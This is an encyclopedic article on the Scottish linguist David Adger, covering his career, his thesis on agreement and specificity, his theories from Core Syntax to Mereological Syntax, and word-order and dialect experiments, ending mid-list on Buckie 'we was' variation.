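# David Adger: his career, his research on syntax and his comments on language models

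## Training, university posts and service to British linguistics

David Adger (born 1967) is a Scottish linguist and Professor of Linguistics at Queen Mary University of London. He studies syntax, or how languages combine words and parts of words into phrases and sentences. Much of his evidence comes from Scottish Gaelic, but he has also worked on dialects of Scots and English, on the Native American language Kiowa and, in experiments, on invented languages. He wrote the textbook *Core Syntax* (2003) and a popular book, *Language Unlimited* (2019). He has been president of the Linguistics Association of Great Britain, and the British Academy elected him a Fellow in 2020.

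### Some basic ideas

On his home page Adger puts the simplest version of his question with a pair of sentences: why does "Lilly bit Anson" mean something different from "Anson bit Lilly"? The words are the same, so the difference must lie in their arrangement. Order is the obvious part of arrangement, but there is more to it than order. Take "old books and papers". Someone who asks a librarian for old books and papers may want only old things, or may want old books plus papers of any age. Both requests use the same words in the same order, and only the grouping differs:

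- old [books and papers]
- [old books] and papers

Linguists use the term "hierarchical structure" for this grouping of words into phrases inside larger phrases. Speech and writing mostly don't mark it, so much of the work in syntax is finding indirect evidence for it.

Adger works within generative grammar, the research programme that Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s. Its practitioners try to describe a speaker's knowledge of language as an explicit system that generates sentences, much as a few axioms generate theorems. A toy grammar for the librarian's phrase, "old books and papers", needs two rules, if bare nouns count as noun phrases. One rule combines an adjective and a noun phrase into a larger noun phrase, and the other joins two noun phrases with "and" to make a noun phrase. If "books" and "papers" are joined before "old" is added, everything is old, but if "old" is added to "books"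 first, the papers can be new. The ambiguity therefore follows from the rules. They also produce phrases of any length, because each rule can apply to its own output.

English speakers say "the divers were leaping", not "the divers was leaping", because the verb has to match its subject in number. Number, person and gender are examples of features, the grammatical properties that syntactic rules refer to. Adger's doctorate was on agreement between verbs and noun phrases, a standard topic in morphosyntax, the area where word forms and sentence structure interact.

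### Edinburgh and Amherst

In a short autobiographical piece for LINGUIST List, *Featured Linguist* (2016), Adger traces his interest in language to reading Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, in which everything has a true name and words create reality, at about the age of eleven. He started inventing languages to see whether they could work like that, and so had to learn how real ones worked. His school taught French, German and later some Latin. The local library had teach-yourself books on many more languages, and works on philology that he admits he could not understand.

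At about sixteen, Adger won a competition for local schools at the University of St Andrews. He spent the £20 prize on second-hand copies of Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* and *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, two founding texts of generative grammar. He could not follow them in much depth, but the idea of studying language by rigorous, mathematical means held his interest.

He went on to study linguistics with artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, a degree that LibraryThing's *David Adger* dates to 1989. His own list of works, *Publications*, includes student papers for Edinburgh's artificial intelligence department and two reports for Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories in Bristol. He stayed at Edinburgh for a master's degree in cognitive science and then a doctorate.

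During his doctorate he spent time as a research student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Emmon Bach, Hagit Borer, Angelika Kratzer and Peggy Speas taught him. The visit was relevant to his thesis, which centred on a theory of meaning from Irene Heim's 1982 Amherst dissertation. He also spent time in the Netherlands, and credits many of his starting ideas to a course in Leiden by Teun Hoekstra, who later examined the thesis.

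### The doctoral thesis

Elisabet Engdahl supervised Adger's thesis, *Functional Heads and Interpretation* (Adger 1994), which examines how agreement relates to whether a noun phrase is read as specific. He first submitted it in October 1993. The 1994 version, with mainly typographic changes, is definitive.

French, for example, has two ways to ask which houses a man has built, *quelles maisons a-t-il construit?* and *quelles maisons a-t-il construites?* In the second, the participle agrees with "houses", which is feminine plural. The linguist Hans-Georg Obenauer had observed that this agreement changes the meaning. Speakers who leave it out are asking what type of houses the man has built, while those who use it have particular houses in mind and want to know which of them he built.

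Adger's explanation relies on a view syntacticians held at the time, that a sentence contains functional heads as well as nouns and verbs. These heads are abstract elements that carry grammatical information such as tense and build phrases around themselves. The head for agreement was called Agr. A noun phrase that moved into its specifier, the position beside it, agreed with the verb.

The other piece was Heim's account of definiteness, in which people in a conversation keep a running file of the things under discussion. "A dog" normally opens a new card in the file, whereas "the dog" has to match a card already there. Heim calls the first phrase novel and the second familiar. Adger let the file include things that the situation supplies without anyone mentioning them, and then added a second trigger for familiarity. A noun phrase in the right structural relation with Agr must match an existing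 card, even if it is not definite, which is why the houses are understood as particular ones.

Molly Diesing had published a rival account in 1992, in which a noun phrase gets the specific reading if it is outside the verb phrase, the part of the sentence built around the verb and its object. The two accounts make the same prediction for Dutch and Turkish objects. To distinguish them, Adger needed a noun phrase that was outside the verb phrase but had no link to agreement, and he found one in Catalan, building on work by Enric Vallduví. In *alguna cosa farem* ("we'll do something"), *alguna cosa* is near the front of the sentence, outside the verb phrase, but it can only mean "something or other". If the verb also has a small object pronoun attached, which Adger treated as a form of agreement, the phrase refers to things already under discussion, such as some of the jobs that someone has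 just complained about.

This is the best argument in the thesis for agreement rather than position, because Diesing's account should allow the specific reading in both sentences. But Adger notes that "everyone", and for some speakers "most", can appear in the front position, which his generalisation would rule out.

English subjects look like a counterexample to Adger's account. They agree with the verb, yet a subject like "many students" can either introduce new people or pick out some of a known group. Engdahl kept pressing him on why languages differed here, and he found an answer only near the end. Agreement is optional in the French question, so speakers can reserve the form with agreement for the familiar reading and use the other form for the rest. English subjects must move to the agreement position, so if that position always forced the familiar reading, speakers could not express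 the other one. The split between optional and obligatory movement held in all the data he knew of, and he derived it from general principles of economy, which rule out unnecessary steps in building a sentence.

He had started with a different topic, measure phrases such as "seventy kilos" in "Anson weighed seventy kilos". These seemed to fall between arguments, the phrases a verb calls for, and adjuncts, which are optional. They resemble arguments because "weigh" in this sense requires one, but they behave differently in some questions. "What did Anson regret that David ate?" is good English, while "What did Anson regret that David weighed?", with "seventy kilos" as the intended answer, is not.

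Then, in what he calls a moment of idle curiosity, he tested measure phrases with a Gaelic speaker, using a construction in which the object has to come before the verb. The measure phrase could not move there. In his final theory, this is because a measure phrase such as "seventy kilos" puts nothing in the file, so it can never match an existing card and therefore cannot enter the relation with Agr. He checked the prediction against Turkish, Spanish, Dutch and French as well as Gaelic, and it held. He left open why measure phrases put nothing in the file, and conceded that he was still some way from his original aim, a theory of the difference between arguments and adjuncts.

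### Posts and fellowships

Adger became a lecturer at the University of York in 1993, while his thesis was still being examined. In 2002 he moved to Queen Mary as Reader in Linguistics, a British rank just below professor, and he became Professor of Linguistics there in 2006. Borer, who had taught him at Amherst, later became a colleague at Queen Mary.

In his Queen Mary University of London staff profile, *Professor David Adger*, he describes his methods as "whatever is useful to get at the question of how syntax works". He works with native speakers, searches electronic text collections and runs experiments with artificial languages. His teaching ranges from first courses on the world's languages to postgraduate syntax, and includes a module in which students construct a language. He is also the contact for *Language and Artificial Intelligence*, a Queen Mary programming module that combines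 the two subjects he chose as an undergraduate. It covers the computational designs of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

He has twice held a Major Research Fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. These fellowships pay for replacement teaching so that an established scholar can finish a long project. The first ran from September 2006 to September 2009, and Queen Mary University of London's *Current and Recent Grants* lists it as "The Grammar-Meaning Connection: Evidence from Scottish Gaelic". Adger writes in *Projects* that he aimed to see whether rethinking how syntactic structure works could make sense of certain ways noun phrases behave across languages. So the fellowship returned to the thesis's concern with grammar and meaning, and to Scottish Gaelic, its main language, but this time he was open to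 revising the theory of structure itself. The work led to his monograph *A Syntax of Substance* (2013).

The second fellowship, "Simplifying and Restricting Syntax", ran from September 2020 to 2022. Since the mid-1990s, most work in Chomsky's framework has treated a phrase as a set whose members are its parts. Adger's aim, more radical than in the first fellowship, was to replace these sets with a formal theory of parts and wholes. MIT Press published the result, *Mereological Syntax*, in 2025.

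Between the two, he and his Queen Mary colleague Daniel Harbour ran a project on the features behind person and number, which the Arts and Humanities Research Council funded from 2009 to 2013. Person and number are among the features in which verbs agree, so this project too continued a line of work from his thesis.

### Offices and honours

Adger was the seventeenth president of the Linguistics Association of Great Britain (LAGB), after Ad Neeleman and before Caroline Heycock. The LAGB is the professional body for academic linguists in Britain. It dates from 1959 and publishes the *Journal of Linguistics*. The LAGB lists Adger's term as 2015 to 2020 on its history page, but as 2016 to 2019 on its page of former presidents. The earlier start is more likely, since the history page also lists Neeleman's term as ending in 2015.

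The association's officers do mostly practical work. At the annual general meeting in September 2015, according to the minutes (LAGB 2015), they were planning the next year's conference and summer school and looking for a venue for 2017. One officer asked members at universities in cities to consider hosting, especially where the association had not met for a long time. Another had added pages to the website on where to study linguistics in Britain and on open access, which makes research free to read online.

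LibraryThing lists Adger as co-editor in chief of the journal *Syntax* from 2007 to 2013, and as founder and co-editor of the book series Oxford Studies in Theoretical Linguistics from 2002. The site's users supply its biographical data, so the dates should be treated with some caution. An editor in chief chooses the referees for each submission and decides, on their advice, what the journal publishes, which gives the role some influence in a field as divided over theory as syntax.

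Adger was elected a Fellow of the British Academy in 2020. The Academy is a self-governing body of humanities and social science scholars that also funds research, and existing Fellows elect the new ones. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Queen Mary academic elected as a Fellow of the British Academy*, 86 people joined that year, 52 of them from British universities. Borer and the sociolinguist Jenny Cheshire, both from Adger's department, were already Fellows. Adger said at the time that he looked forward to helping the Academy show how much the humanities and social sciences matter in people's lives.

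## Theoretical work from Core Syntax to Mereological Syntax

Most of the evidence in Adger's theoretical work consists of judgements. A syntactician makes up a sentence and asks whether native speakers find it possible. For a 2024 lecture, *Why is syntax local where it is, and not where it isn’t?*, Adger took his examples from Le Guin's Earthsea novels:

- The boat that Tenar learned that Ged sailed is Lookfar.
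- The boat that Tenar asked where Ged sailed is Lookfar.

Most speakers accept the first and reject the second, although it is easy to work out what the second would mean: Ged sailed a boat somewhere, Tenar asked where, and the boat is called Lookfar. Linguists call the embedded question "where Ged sailed" an island, a part of a sentence that a question word or other phrase cannot move out of.

A theory also has to make few assumptions. A long enough list of good and bad sentences could match every judgement without explaining any of them, so syntacticians prefer a small set of rules that predicts the judgements. Much of Adger's case against the standard theory concerns how many extra assumptions it needs.

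### *Core Syntax* and feature checking

*Core Syntax* (2003) is Adger's textbook on minimalism, a version of generative grammar dating from the 1990s in which linguists try to derive syntax from as few operations as possible. The main operation is Merge, which combines two syntactic objects into a larger one and can apply to its own output.

In *Core Syntax*, features determine what can merge and what has to move. Some features, such as plural on "books", contribute to meaning. Others are uninterpretable and only impose a grammatical requirement. Each uninterpretable feature must match a feature elsewhere in the sentence, which checks and deletes it. "She devoured" is ungrammatical because "devour" has an uninterpretable noun feature but no object to check it. Some uninterpretable features are also strong, which Adger marks with a star. A strong feature needs its match close by, so it can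 force a phrase to move.

"What has she eaten?" comes together from the bottom up:

1. Merge combines "eat" with "what", which checks the verb's noun feature.
2. Merge adds v, a head that introduces the person doing the eating, and then "she".
3. Merge adds "have", the head for the perfect. It fixes the form of the verb as "eaten".
4. Merge adds T, the head for tense. Present tense turns "have" into "has", which moves up to T. T also has a strong feature that a noun phrase must check, so "she" moves to the position beside it. The order is now "she has eaten what".
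5. Merge adds C, the head that marks a clause as a statement or a question. In an English main clause, a question C gives T a strong feature, and "has" moves to C. The order is now "has she eaten what".
6. C also has a strong uninterpretable wh-feature. "What" has the matching feature and moves to the front to check it.

The features in the last two steps are independent. In "I wonder what she has eaten", the question word moves but "has" stays in place, because the feature on T is weak in embedded questions. Mandarin question words stay where the answer would go, which a weak wh-feature on C would allow. But the star records this difference between English and Mandarin without explaining it.

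Asudeh and Toivonen (2006), in *Symptomatic imperfections*, reviewed the book alongside a rival textbook by Andrew Radford. They called its first chapter "uniformly excellent" and liked its exercises and its range of languages, which includes Hopi, Chinook and Welsh. They found its theory largely coherent and credited Adger with some novel analyses, including the Hierarchy of Projections, which fixes the order of heads such as C, T and v.

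Asudeh and Toivonen were criticizing minimalism itself, and they thought a textbook was a fair test of it because a textbook has to put a framework's proposals together. They argued that minimalism had become a theory about matching features on words, much like some of its competitors but less formally explicit. They also thought it no longer needed movement. Adger replied in the same journal. In *Response to David Adger’s ‘Remarks on Minimalist feature theory and Move’*, Asudeh and Toivonen (2006) granted that he had made several valuable points but complained that in places he had argued against claims they had never made. Adger later published two papers on the theory of features, one in 2010 and one with Peter Svenonius in 2011.

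### The Person Case Constraint

French speakers put unstressed object pronouns before the verb, and can use two at once. *Paul le lui présentera* means "Paul will introduce him to her". But speakers can't say *Paul me lui présentera* for "Paul will introduce me to her", and instead say *Paul me présentera à elle*. The intended meaning makes sense, and each pronoun is acceptable without the other.

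This is an effect of the Person Case Constraint. In its usual form, if the direct and indirect objects are both weak pronouns, the direct object has to be third person. In some languages the constraint applies to agreement markers on the verb instead.

One influential account of the constraint, developed in the early 2000s by Elena Anagnostopoulou and by Susana Béjar and Milan Rezac, is that a single head has to check the person features of both objects but can do so only once. The indirect object is higher in the structure, so it gets checked first. This isn't a problem for *le*, which has no person feature to check, but it leaves the feature on *me* unchecked.

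Adger and Harbour circulated a different account, based partly on Kiowa, in 2005 and published it in the journal *Syntax* in 2007. In their account, the head that introduces the recipient requires the recipient to have a feature of the kind that first and second person pronouns have. This requirement builds into the grammar the fact that recipients are normally animate. They also propose that a head cannot use a feature it requires of its specifier, the phrase beside it, to check anything lower down. The direct object is lower down, so the feature on *me* goes unchecked.

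Both accounts predict the French facts, and both need *lui* to have a person feature that *le* lacks. Adger and Harbour connect that difference to animacy. The "syncretisms" in their title, *The Syntax and Syncretisms of the Person Case Constraint*, are a related pattern in which one form has two uses. *Me* means both "me" and "to me", while the third person has separate forms, *le* and *lui*. If *me* has the recipient's feature even as a direct object, the shared form is less surprising.

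### Nouns in *A Syntax of Substance*

In *Core Syntax*, a phrase gets its category from its head. T and the material below it form a tense phrase, even when T is not pronounced. *A Syntax of Substance* (2013) has no separate functional heads such as T and takes its labels from a fixed sequence of categories, which for a clause runs roughly from V through v and T to C. Merge can combine an object with itself, which gives a set with one member, and this new object can take the next label in the sequence. A sentence therefore still has a tense layer but no tense head.

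In this system, a bare root such as "side" cannot combine directly with an argument. The phrase "side of the table" is an apparent counterexample. A side is always the side of something, so "of the table" looks like the noun's complement, much as "the table" is the complement of "paint" in "paint the table".

Adger argues that the relation comes from the structure of the noun phrase, not from the noun's meaning. "Side" describes only a kind of substance, hence the book's title, and a higher layer of the noun phrase introduces "of the table" and relates the two. He analyses nouns such as "hand", "edge" and "mother" in the same way.

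Word order gives this some support. If "of the table" were the complement of "side", one would expect them to be adjacent, but in French *le côté gauche de la table* ("the left side of the table") the adjective *gauche* comes between them. The evidence isn't decisive, since a theory with noun complements can get the same order by moving the noun leftwards past the adjective.

Adger later gave up the idea of merging a word with itself. Set theory distinguishes a word from the set that contains only that word. In a conference abstract, *Mereological Syntax* (2023), he observed that syntax doesn't seem to treat the two differently, and he treated this as an argument against using sets.

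### What is wrong with sets

In Chomsky's current formulation, Merge takes "like" and "Mo", the name of a cat in Adger's examples, and forms the set {like, Mo}. It can also take something from inside an object and merge it with the whole. This turns {we, {like, Mo}} into {Mo, {we, {like, Mo}}}, the structure of "Mo, we like". Adger considers this an achievement, because other theories need extra machinery for such long-distance connections. But he thinks Merge needs too many supplementary theories of its own.

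One of these is a theory of labels. The set {like, Mo} is a new object, and nothing in it indicates whether it is a verb phrase or a noun phrase, but later steps depend on the difference. Chomsky at first included the label γ in the set, as {γ, {α, β}}. This was redundant, and γ had no other role in the syntax. The simpler version, {α, β}, needs separate rules to determine the label, and Adger finds all the existing proposals for such rules problematic.

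The other main problem is distinguishing copies of one item from separate items. In many analyses, the subject of "Mo grew" starts in the object position, since Mo is the one that changes, and then moves. Merge builds {grew, Mo}, adds v, and merges Mo again to give {Mo, {v, {grew, Mo}}}. In "Mo grew Mo", one Mo grows another, as a gardener grows tomatoes. The second Mo is a separate item, but the set is the same. Syntacticians have added indices, memory stores and other devices to tell the two cases apart.

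Supporters of Merge have their own answer in *Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge* (2023), which Chomsky co-wrote. It models Merge with Hopf algebras, which have one operation for putting things together and another for taking them apart. In this model, the cancellation of the deeper copy follows from the algebra. If that is right, handling copies requires fewer extra assumptions than Adger suggests, but he objects to the sets themselves, which look the same either way.

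### Subjoin

Adger's alternative is the subject of *Mereological Syntax*, which came out in November 2025 and is open access. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes. In place of Merge he proposes an operation called Subjoin, which inserts one object into another. Adger (2024), in *Mereological syntax and successive cyclicity*, sets out the two definitions side by side:

- Merge(α, β) = {α, β}
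- Subjoin(α, β) = β, changed so that α < β

The symbol < means "is a proper part of". Subjoin makes no new object that would need a label. If V subjoins to v, the result is still v, now with V as a part. When Mo moves, Subjoin makes the same Mo part of a second object while it remains part of the first. "Mo grew" therefore contains one Mo, whereas "Mo grew Mo" contains two.

Parthood is also transitive, which means that a part of a part is a part of the whole. Phrases work like this too, since a word inside a phrase is also inside the sentence that contains the phrase. Set membership is not transitive, so theories based on Merge have to define containment separately.

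Ordinary mereology doesn't distinguish kinds of part, which makes it poorly suited to sentences. Adger therefore borrows the philosopher Kit Fine's idea that things can be parts in different ways. The letter n is part of the word "on" in one way and part of the alphabet in another. In Adger's system, the first object to subjoin to something is its 1-part, the second is its 2-part, and a third can't subjoin.

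The 1-parts form the spine of a clause, in which V is part of v, v of T, and T of C. Subjects, objects, subordinate clauses and fronted question words are 2-parts, the equivalent of specifiers.

### Angular Locality and step-by-step movement

Long-distance movement appears to stop at every clause boundary on the way. In Scottish Gaelic, the word for "that" changes from *gun* to *a* in each clause that a question word passes through. Afrikaans speakers can pronounce the question phrase again at each stop.

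The standard explanation is that certain stretches of structure, called phases, are closed to operations from outside except at their edges. But syntacticians have to list which categories are phases and stipulate that their edges are open. The usual list has C and v, and others have added so many more that Adger wonders whether every phrase might be a phase.

He replaces phases with a condition called Angular Locality. An object α already part of the structure can subjoin to β only if α is a part, in a single dimension, of some γ that is a 1-part of β. In a diagram, where 1-parts slope one way and 2-parts the other, the path from α up to β can turn at most one corner.

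Something deep inside a 2-part is therefore stuck there. It can get out only by first becoming a 2-part of the phrase that contains it, because 2-parthood is transitive. This is how it works in "Guess who you said jumped":

1. "Who" is a 2-part of v in the lower clause. It subjoins to the lower T and then to the lower C.
2. The lower clause becomes a 2-part of O, a category on the spine of "said" that introduces its clausal object.
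3. Since "who" is a 2-part of the lower C, and that C is a 2-part of O, "who" is a 2-part of O as well.
4. O is a 1-part of the higher C, so "who" can subjoin to the higher C, where English speakers pronounce it.

If "who" skips the lower C, it never becomes a 2-part of O and cannot leave. The stop at the clause boundary therefore follows from the condition, without a list of phases. The system also has two stipulations, the single corner and the limit of two dimensions, and Adger marked the second "for now!" on a slide. But these two stipulations replace both the list of phases and the rule about edges, and they also have consequences for islands.

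Angular Locality also rules out sideways movement, from one branch of a structure to another that doesn't contain it. By contrast, *Hochschild Cocycle and Universality of Merge* (2026), which continues the algebraic approach, includes sideways combinations in its general model alongside the two familiar kinds of Merge.

### An island worked through

"Guess what you asked who bought" is bad for most speakers. The lower clause is a question, so "who" subjoins to its C. That C now has T as its 1-part and "who" as its 2-part, so nothing else can subjoin to it. "What" therefore cannot leave the clause through the lower C, and it cannot go directly to the higher C because that path turns too many corners.

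Phase theory alone doesn't predict this result. Merge allows a category to have several specifiers, so "what" could stop beside "who" at the edge of the clause and then move on. To rule the sentence out, syntacticians add a principle that C attracts the closest question word and a ban on extra specifiers in certain clauses. Other islands have needed other principles, and Adger calls the resulting collection a "hodge-podge".

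A strict ban would wrongly rule out sentences like "Which cake did Ans forget who had put in the fridge?", which some English speakers accept. Hebrew, Norwegian and Danish allow similar sentences. Following work on Danish by Anne Mette Nyvad and colleagues, Adger assumes that these speakers have an extra category above C, which gives phrases a second way to move out of the clause.

This looks like a patch, but it leads to a new prediction. The extra category lets "which cake" out of a clause while "who" or "where" stays at its edge, but it doesn't let both phrases out of the same clause. Adger gives this contrast:

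- Which cake were we told that we should enquire where we should put?
- Which cake did we enquire where she was told we should put?

In the first sentence, "where" stays in its original clause, and speakers who allow such movement accept the sentence. In the second, both "which cake" and "where" have left the lowest clause, and Adger marks the sentence as impossible. He calls this the Wh-Island Re-Emergence effect and also reports it in Norwegian, Danish and Hebrew.

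The two English sentences are about equally long, so length alone cannot explain the contrast. But a listener to the second has to keep track of two displaced phrases across a clause boundary, which may be hard for reasons unrelated to grammar. Engdahl, Adger's thesis supervisor, attributed a similar case to processing in 1986. She constructed a Swedish sentence in which three phrases leave one clause, and said it would sound extremely odd. She didn't think the grammar could exclude it, because the grammar would then have to count. Adger's system doesn't have to count, because the clause has no way out left for another phrase. Ratings of matched sentences would help to separate the two explanations.

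Bulgarian seems to contradict the prediction, since speakers can move two question words out of one clause, as in their equivalent of "Who do you think went where?". In a well-known analysis, the question words form a cluster, but in current terms this requires sideways movement, which Angular Locality forbids. Adger proposes a new analysis, which he calls declustering. In a blog post about the book, *Mereological Syntax* (2023), he says declustering correctly predicts that the re-emergence effect is absent in such languages.

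### Noun phrases, subjects and open problems

The same reasoning extends to noun phrases. "Who did you see a picture of?" is good, but "Who did you see Anson's picture of?" is much worse. Adger proposes that in a definite or specific noun phrase, something subjoins to D, the category of "the", and uses up its only exit. In "a picture of", the exit is free. *Mereological Syntax and Noun Phrase Islands* combines this proposal with the structure of nouns from *A Syntax of Substance*, where "of" phrases enter high in the noun phrase. Earlier accounts had explained the restriction by meaning, but Adger explains it by structure, as his thesis had done for specific readings.

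"Who did you see the picture of?" falls somewhere in between. Adger suggests that English "the" is ambiguous between two articles that German distinguishes, and that only the weak one lets "who" move out of the phrase. He thinks English speakers find the weak reading harder to reach, so they rate the sentence lower. Similarly, he argues that phrases can move out of a subject unless it is the topic (what the sentence is about), and that listeners tend to take subjects as topics. This fits the mixed results of experiments in several languages, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a low rating can mean either that the grammar excludes a sentence or that listeners missed the right analysis.

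Adger acknowledges that his system leaves several problems unsolved. It doesn't explain every case in which a sentence is bad because a similar phrase intervenes between a moved phrase and its starting point. Infinitives are also a problem. In "Who does Anson seem to like?", both "who" and "Anson" have left the infinitive, which a 2-part with one exit shouldn't allow. He concludes that such clauses must be 1-parts, but hasn't yet worked out what that implies for their meaning. He also has no explanation of why Afrikaans speakers can repeat a question phrase at each stop and English speakers can't. In his 2024 lecture, he said that adjuncts, the optional phrases that his thesis had set out to distinguish from arguments, "are still a magical mystery to me".

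## Evidence from dialects, fieldwork and experiments

A syntactician who makes up a test sentence usually knows which judgement would help the theory. Adger has also worked with people who have no stake in the result. Some learned part of an invented language in an experiment, some talked to an interviewer in their own dialect, and others spoke Kiowa or Scottish Gaelic.

### Word order in the noun phrase

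The phrase "these two red cars" consists of a demonstrative, a numeral, an adjective and a noun. Four words can come in 24 orders, but languages strongly favour a few of them. Nearly half the languages in one large sample have either the English order or its mirror image, "cars red two these", which is the order in Thai.

Syntacticians explain this by grouping the words as [these [two [red cars]]]. The adjective combines with the noun, the numeral with the result, and the demonstrative with all of that. At each step a language can put the new word before or after the group, so the three choices give eight orders. Linguists call these orders homomorphic because they preserve the grouping. They are a third of the possible orders, but more than 80% of the languages in the sample use one of them. "Cars these two red" isn't homomorphic, because the demonstrative separates the adjective from its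 noun.

Linguists can't settle why this is so by counting languages, because related languages inherit word order from a common ancestor and they have good descriptions of noun phrases in only about 700 languages. Adger therefore turned to an experiment with Jennifer Culbertson, who studies language learning at the University of Edinburgh.

Culbertson and Adger (2014), in *Language learners privilege structured meaning over surface frequency*, taught English speakers a version of English in which the noun comes first. The learners, whom they recruited online, saw phrases such as "green car" and "this car" and learned to translate them as "car green" and "car this". They never met two modifiers together during training. Then they had to translate "this green car", and the options included these two:

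- car this green
- car green this

Both answers fit everything the learners had been taught. "Car this green" keeps "this" before "green", as in every English phrase of this kind they had heard. "Car green this" reverses that order but preserves the grouping [this [green car]]. If the learners had relied on which words usually follow which, they should have chosen "car this green", but they overwhelmingly chose "car green this".

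Martin, Ratitamkul and colleagues, including Adger and Culbertson, repeated the test in a laboratory with 104 students in Edinburgh (*Cross-linguistic evidence for cognitive universals in the noun phrase*, 2019). Each student learned two of the three kinds of modifier over 30 training trials, then translated 30 phrases that contained both. The team ran the same experiment in Bangkok with 105 Thai speakers, who learned a version of Thai with the modifiers before the noun. The table gives the average share of homomorphic answers.

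| Modifiers | English speakers | Thai speakers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Demonstrative and adjective | 87.8% | 93.3% |
| Numeral and adjective | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Demonstrative and numeral | 68.9% | 79.4% |

All six figures are reliably above chance. The Thai results count against the objection that the preference might be limited to English speakers, or to languages in which the noun comes first. They also fit a pattern across languages, in which orders that break up the grouping are rare after the noun and rarer still before it. Several syntactic theories predict this difference. The Thai speakers, who were tested on modifiers before the noun, showed the stronger preference.

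But all the Thai students knew some English, in which modifiers come before the noun in a homomorphic order. Eight said English had influenced their answers. Martin and colleagues therefore couldn't attribute the Thai students' stronger preference to a general restriction on word order.

### Reversing the words

A learner could also get the homomorphic answer without any grouping, by reversing the word order. "This green car" backwards is "car green this", so someone who noticed in training that "green car" became "car green" could keep reversing phrases. A Thai speaker could do the same in the other direction.

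Many of the original participants seem to have done this. In *Do learners’ word order preferences reflect hierarchical language structure?*, Martin, Abels and colleagues (2019) went back to 89 strategy descriptions from the first experiment in the 2014 study and found that participants described some kind of reversal in 47 of them.

The team, which again included Adger and Culbertson, then removed the English words. They invented a language called Nápíjò and told participants that about 10,000 people spoke it in rural Southeast Asia. Participants learned its words from pictures, so there was no English phrase on the screen for them to reverse. A cartoon girl pointed at an object to show "this" or "that".

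In the first version, which had a single noun meaning "feather", participants showed no preference for either order. Some hadn't worked out what the noun meant, and they could ignore it because it never changed. When the team used three nouns, participants preferred "mug red this" to "mug this red" but still had no preference between "mugs red two" and "mugs two red". A third version with more adjectives gave the same results. Only one of the 185 participants in the final analysis mentioned reversing anything.

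Without the trick, the preference found in 2014 survives only for adjectives and demonstratives, which are furthest apart in the proposed grouping. The missing preference is a problem for treating the earlier experiments as evidence for the whole hierarchy, because "two" should also be outside the group "red mugs". The authors suggest that learners may fall back on English order when two modifiers are at similar distances from the noun. They also say the task may have hidden a weaker preference.

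### Speakers of Kîîtharaka

Besides reversal, there was another possible explanation. Speakers could have carried the grouping over from their own language to the new one, since English and Thai are both homomorphic. To rule this out, the researchers needed speakers whose language is not homomorphic.

Kîîtharaka, a Bantu language of Kenya, has the order "cars these two red". If its speakers reverse this order, they get "red two these cars", with the adjective furthest from the noun. If they expect a new language to separate adjectives from nouns as theirs does, they should also avoid homomorphic orders.

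In *A Universal Cognitive Bias in Word Order*, Martin, Adger and colleagues (2024) tested adults who spoke only Kîîtharaka and found that their preferences matched those of English speakers. Exposure to English couldn't explain this result, though it might have explained the one in Bangkok. This is the strongest evidence in the series that the preference doesn't come from the learner's first language, but it comes from speakers of a single language, and adults who already know a language aren't in the same position as children learning their first.

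### Syntax, meaning or the world

The Kîîtharaka study concludes that "universal cognitive representations" help to shape word order, a phrase that leaves open whether the representations belong to syntax. Adger and Culbertson had related the grouping to meaning: an adjective describes a kind of thing, a numeral counts things of that kind, and a demonstrative picks out particular ones.

In *From the world to word order*, Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby (2020) went further, arguing that people could learn the grouping by observing the world. Wine is typically red or white, and Dalmatians have spots, but few things come in a typical number, and almost nothing is typically "this" rather than "that". Adjectives would then be closest to nouns because properties are most closely associated with objects.

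They measured association by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if words combined at random:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

In their made-up example, a collection of texts contains "red wine" and "spotted dog" 1,000 times each, "red dog" ten times and "spotted wine" once. "Red wine" has a PMI of 0.99, so it occurs about twice as often as chance predicts. "Red dog" has a PMI of −5.67, so it occurs at about a fiftieth of the chance rate. In real texts from 25 languages, average PMI with the noun was highest for adjectives, lower for numerals and lowest for demonstratives, which matches the order of closeness to the noun in the syntacticians' grouping.

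They also asked English speakers who knew no sign language to describe pictures with their hands. Among the 16 people whose gestures they analysed, only 2% of the sequences broke the grouping. The most common sequences also differed from English order, so the participants weren't just translating word by word. But English speakers already know a homomorphic language, and a gesture sequence may correspond to several short sentences rather than one noun phrase.

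In a second gesture experiment, people had to convey either texture or size. Size words have lower PMI with nouns than texture words, so the theory predicts a weaker preference for the grouping when people convey size. People broke the grouping in 25% of sequences for size and 11% for texture, but the difference was statistically reliable only when the researchers added the data from the first experiment.

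This explanation still needs syntax. Eyes come in pairs more predictably than they come in blue, yet English speakers say "two blue eyes", not "blue two eyes". Because speakers order whole categories of words rather than deciding noun by noun, Culbertson and colleagues keep a level of linguistic structure between knowledge of the world and word order. Their disagreement with a strongly innate account is about where that structure comes from.

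The preference for preserving the hierarchy may not be specific to language either. Culbertson and Kirby (2016), in *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, attribute it to a general preference for simple rules. A homomorphic order takes three choices, one for each modifier, whereas "cars these two red" takes those three plus a rule that moves the noun to the front. They also argue that a weak preference can have a large effect as each generation learns from the last, so the large imbalance across languages doesn't require a strong innate constraint. The artificial-language experiments are evidence that people base their guesses on grouping rather than word sequence, but they can't show whether the hierarchy comes from innate syntax or is learned from the world.

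### "We was" and "we were"

In these experiments, people chose between word orders in a language that was new to them. Adger's work with the sociolinguist Jennifer Smith concerns choices that people make in their own speech. Smith recorded conversations in Buckie, a fishing town in north-east Scotland, where the same person may say both "we was" and "we were". Such variation is hard to explain with a theory that describes a speaker's knowledge as a set of definite rules. One response is to assume that each speaker has two grammars, and another is to add probabilities to the rules.

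Adger proposed a different answer in *Combinatorial variability* (2006), and he and Smith developed the approach in *Variation in agreement* (2010). They attribute the variation to the vocabulary. The syntax builds one structure, but several entries for the verb can fit it, and some of these entries are pronounced the same. The features that distinguish the entries are uninterpretable, so the choice between them doesn't affect meaning.

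For the past tense of "be" with pronouns, the model has five entries:

- "was", for a singular subject
- "were", for a plural subject
- "was", for a subject that includes the speaker or the person addressed
- "was", for a subject that includes the speaker
- "were", for a subject that includes the person addressed but not the speaker

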